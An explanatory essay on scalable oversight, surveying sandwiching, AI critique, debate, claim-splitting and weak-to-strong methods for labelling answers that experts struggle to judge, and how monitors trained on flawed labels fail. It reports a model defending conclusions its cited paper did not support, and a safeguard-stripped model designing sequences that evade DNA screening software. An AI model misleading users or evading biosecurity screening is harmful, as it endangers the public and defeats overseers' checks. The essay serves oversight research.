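Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a specialist answers 75% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The specialist works out an answer to each question and labels the model's answer "wrong" if it differs. They disagree on 30% of the questions. The specialist is mistaken on 22.5% of all questions and the model on 7.5%, so three-quarters of the "wrong" labels are the specialist's mistakes.

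The same specialist, with no more expertise, may do much better by checking the model's sources. If these checks catch 60% of the model's errors and wrongly flag 2% of its correct answers, the specialist will flag 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 18 of the 900 correct ones. About 77% of the answers labelled "wrong" will then be wrong.

In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, three biologists with PhDs spent about 22 hours in conversation with the pre-release models and were generally impressed. But they caught GPT-5.5 drawing conclusions that the paper it cited did not support, and it kept defending those conclusions until the biologists pointed out the error. Finding a mistake like that requires reading the paper, which is easier than outscoring the model on a virology test.

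Doctors have also improved answers that were better than their own. In OpenAI's first HealthBench tests, doctors' unaided answers scored lowest, but doctors raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models by editing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. By April 2025, newer models were outscoring the doctors without these edits.

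### Non-experts with AI help

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI on work they could not judge well unaided, and a developer can use each of them to produce labels. Researchers often test these methods by sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts judge a model's answers with AI help, and researchers compare their verdicts with those of experts. The model is sandwiched between the non-experts, who are worse at the task than it is, and the experts, who can still judge its work.

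In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people question a chatbot before answering multiple-choice questions. People and chatbot together did better than either alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Many participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the chatbot's when they didn't. That strategy detects no errors, and it will stop helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

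Recchia and colleagues then tested people on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, using questions on which the model was right 75% of the time. In the first study, 192 people were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, less than the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with it.

In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% when GPT-4 also suggested what to look up. Ten people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

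Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such labels. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will get 75% of the labels right and catch no errors. Online research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that any evidence for one part of an answer increased people's trust in all of it.

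These labels were not especially cheap either, since the freelancers earned at least $17.50 per question, compared with the $25 that the earlier budgets assumed for a doctor's ten-minute reading.

### Critique by a second model

In another method, a second model criticises the answer before the labeller gives a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with weaker language models as the labellers. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. Test cases and hidden solutions showed whether that verdict was right.

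They compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more of the correct ones. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a developer could get most of the benefit from one critique per answer.

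The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and they have not tested whether the result holds in fields where software can't mark the answers.

AI critics have done badly on real scientific work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 91 author-confirmed errors in published papers. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors or had a precision above 6.1%. Current models may do much better, but a labeller who received objections of that quality would spend most of their time rejecting false alarms.

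People may also accept criticisms that they can't assess. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists judged AI-written criticisms of published papers. One scientist marked three criticisms of the same paper as correct, noting each time that the analysis was outside their expertise but the criticism seemed reasonable. A monitor trained on such labels would learn which criticisms sound plausible.

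### Debate before a judge

In a debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the judge could not see the text under discussion, because the debaters could quote the useful passages. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that hiding the text creates an artificial barrier. Some newer tests also withhold source texts, including *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles. A doctor labelling a chatbot's answer can usually look up the articles, so debate may help less.

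In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no hidden sources debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Non-expert judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure was low because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief. When a single adviser argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

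Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy. The published percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates, so the 95% range for the final accuracy is about 47% to 67%. A developer could not rely on individual labels this inaccurate. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%, which is still poor for a reference label.

AI judges were much more accurate to begin with, and debate had mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

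### Splitting an answer into claims

A labeller who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web for evidence on each one, quote what it found and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They used the most common verdict as the label and the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

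The model's labels were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Giving those sentences to people raised the accuracy of the whole set to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people could also see the model's search results and quotations, though practice may have contributed, since some of them had done the task before.

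Showing people the model's reasoning and verdict in addition to the evidence did not improve their accuracy, because they tended to follow the model when it was wrong. After more practice, even the evidence alone no longer helped them.

This arrangement saves a lot of labour, because people read only 15% of the sentences. However, about 125 of the model's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences where it was confident, so no person saw them. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may have inflated the measured accuracy.

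Splitting an answer into separate facts may help less when the hard part is the reasoning, as it often is in law. Recchia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break long answers into facts, checked the facts by web search and had the model combine the results. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

### Weak-to-strong training

Sandwiching, critique, debate and splitting are ways to get better labels. In weak-to-strong training, the developer instead accepts labels from a weaker source and hopes that a strong model trained on them will become more accurate than that source. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen. A strong model may already be able to recognise a wrong dose, so the labels mainly have to show it what to look for. If the strong model is a monitor, the weaker source could be a group of fallible experts.

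Researchers have since tried to limit the damage from bad labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model predicts which questions it can answer and learns from the weak labels only on the others. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a separate model that predicts which weak labels are reliable, so the developer can discard the rest. Training that model requires some questions with known answers, which a developer lacks when no expert can judge the answers.

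*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a student model trained only on mathematics, with a small specialist model as its teacher, improved from 38.9% to 56.5% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, passing the teacher's 51.8%. But the teacher was "weak" only in size, and the student started well below it, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the teacher knows less than the student.

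Training can average out random mistakes in the labels, but not systematic ones. For example, if specialists all believe the same outdated advice about a drug, a monitor trained on their labels may learn to flag the correct advice. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis in which briefly training a strong model on biased weak labels does not in general lead to the right answers, however many labels there are. Two other common strategies also fail in that analysis.

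### The circularity problem

Researchers tested all of these methods against an answer key, which in expert fields usually comes from experts. A method that repeats the experts' mistakes can therefore score higher than one that is always right. Similarly, a monitor that misses the same errors as its annotators can score higher than a better monitor.

A sandwiching experiment avoids this only if its experts are reliable, so it can test a method only on questions that experts could have labelled themselves. Applying the results to harder questions relies on the hope that a method that raises non-experts to the level of experts will also raise experts above their own level. This is a guess, and there is some evidence against it. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debate. In all four, the supervisor succeeded less often as the supervised system became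 stronger.

Jain and colleagues expect it to become harder to collect expert labels good enough to show whether a method helps. Elasky and colleagues chose to test on programming and logic because most of the benchmarks they considered were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels.

### Questions with known answers

One approach is to build questions whose answers are known in advance but withheld from everyone being tested. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 problems in computational biology with simulated data. Because OpenAI wrote the process that generates the data, it knows the correct result without relying on an expert's analysis. It adjusted the problems so that any reasonable choice of method gives an accepted answer and plausible mistakes do not. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems.

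The reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours. At OpenAI's rate of $200 an hour, an expert answer would cost $4,000 to $8,000, while running a model costs several dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% in a more intensive mode, so a monitor would have many wrong answers to catch. A researcher could have non-experts judge those answers with and without a critic, then score their verdicts against the simulation.

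The method covers only what someone can simulate. Real data may have faults the designer never thought of, and no one can simulate whether a lawyer's advice was wise.

### Labels that arrive later

Developers can also wait for events to settle the question or, in a few fields, have software check the reasoning. The table compares the options.

| Source of the label | Time | Main cost | What it leaves out |
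|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | None once the problem exists | Expert time to design and review it | Anything that nobody can simulate |
| A later diagnosis | Days to years | Follow-up and access to records | Patients who never have the decisive test |
| A ruling on appeal | Months to years | Little, beyond waiting | Disputes that settle or that nobody appeals |
| A laboratory experiment | Hours to months | Staff and materials | Work that is too dangerous or expensive |
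| A formal proof | Often seconds to check, much longer to write | Translating the claim into formal language | Claims that have no formal version |

Outcomes are better labels for predictions than for advice. If a chatbot says that a lump is benign, a biopsy can show whether it was right. But if it wrongly advises healthy adults to take a single 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol, most who did so would come to no harm, so a label based on the outcome would usually mark the bad advice as safe. Bad advice also causes no harm to record if someone corrects it in time, for example when a pharmacist changes a dose before the patient takes it.

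Appeals have a different weakness, because a higher court may change the law instead of clarifying what it already was. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision on guns and restraining orders, for example, made a previously wrong answer correct.

A developer could use a few hundred cases with confirmed diagnoses to estimate how often specialists mislabel that kind of case, and then decide how far to trust their labels on cases without a confirmed diagnosis. The confirmed cases need to resemble ordinary ones, which is hard to arrange if doctors order the confirming test mainly for patients who worry them.

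Formal checking goes furthest in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so no mathematician has to follow the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. In medicine and law, only fragments such as a dose limit or a filing deadline have a formal version. Even these can be awkward to apply automatically, as Kousar and colleagues found with printed dose limits.

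### Harm labels cannot wait for outcomes

Labellers cannot wait for real-world outcomes to show whether an answer enables catastrophic misuse. An attack would prove the answer dangerous, but by then the label would be too late. The absence of an attack is little evidence that an answer is safe, since few people who receive a dangerous answer would try to use it. Testing whether the instructions work could itself create the danger.

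These labels therefore depend on specialists' predictions, in a field where SecureBio found that models outscore specialists on written tests. A biologist may not recognise that an unfamiliar suggestion would work, or may be alarmed by one that wouldn't.

Developers can sometimes test one step safely. SecureBio checked whether a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed could design genetic sequences that get past the screening software used by companies that make DNA. The software gave a definite result, and the model got past one commercial program on most attempts. But the label also depended on what that meant, which SecureBio's staff had to judge without a test. They concluded that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out.

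### Does checking stay easier than answering?

Scalable oversight depends on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is often true in mathematics and programming, where a short test can expose a wrong solution that took hours to write. But Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to show that a subtly faulty program was wrong, although they could write a correct program for the same problem.

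In science, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* argues that AI has made criticism easy to produce, but that it remains hard to verify claims and identify the most important flaws. Better models could make this checking harder or easier. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger models' answers harder to criticise, but larger models were also better critics.

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of error. An invented legal case or a dose above the printed limit stays easy to check however capable the model becomes, because a person can read the evidence in an outside source. Judging whether a treatment is the best one for a particular patient, or whether an untested experiment would work, takes much the same knowledge as answering the question, so experts lose their advantage over the model on those questions first. A developer can prepare by having labellers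 record whether each verdict came from a source, a calculation or their own judgement, and by giving them the option "could not verify".
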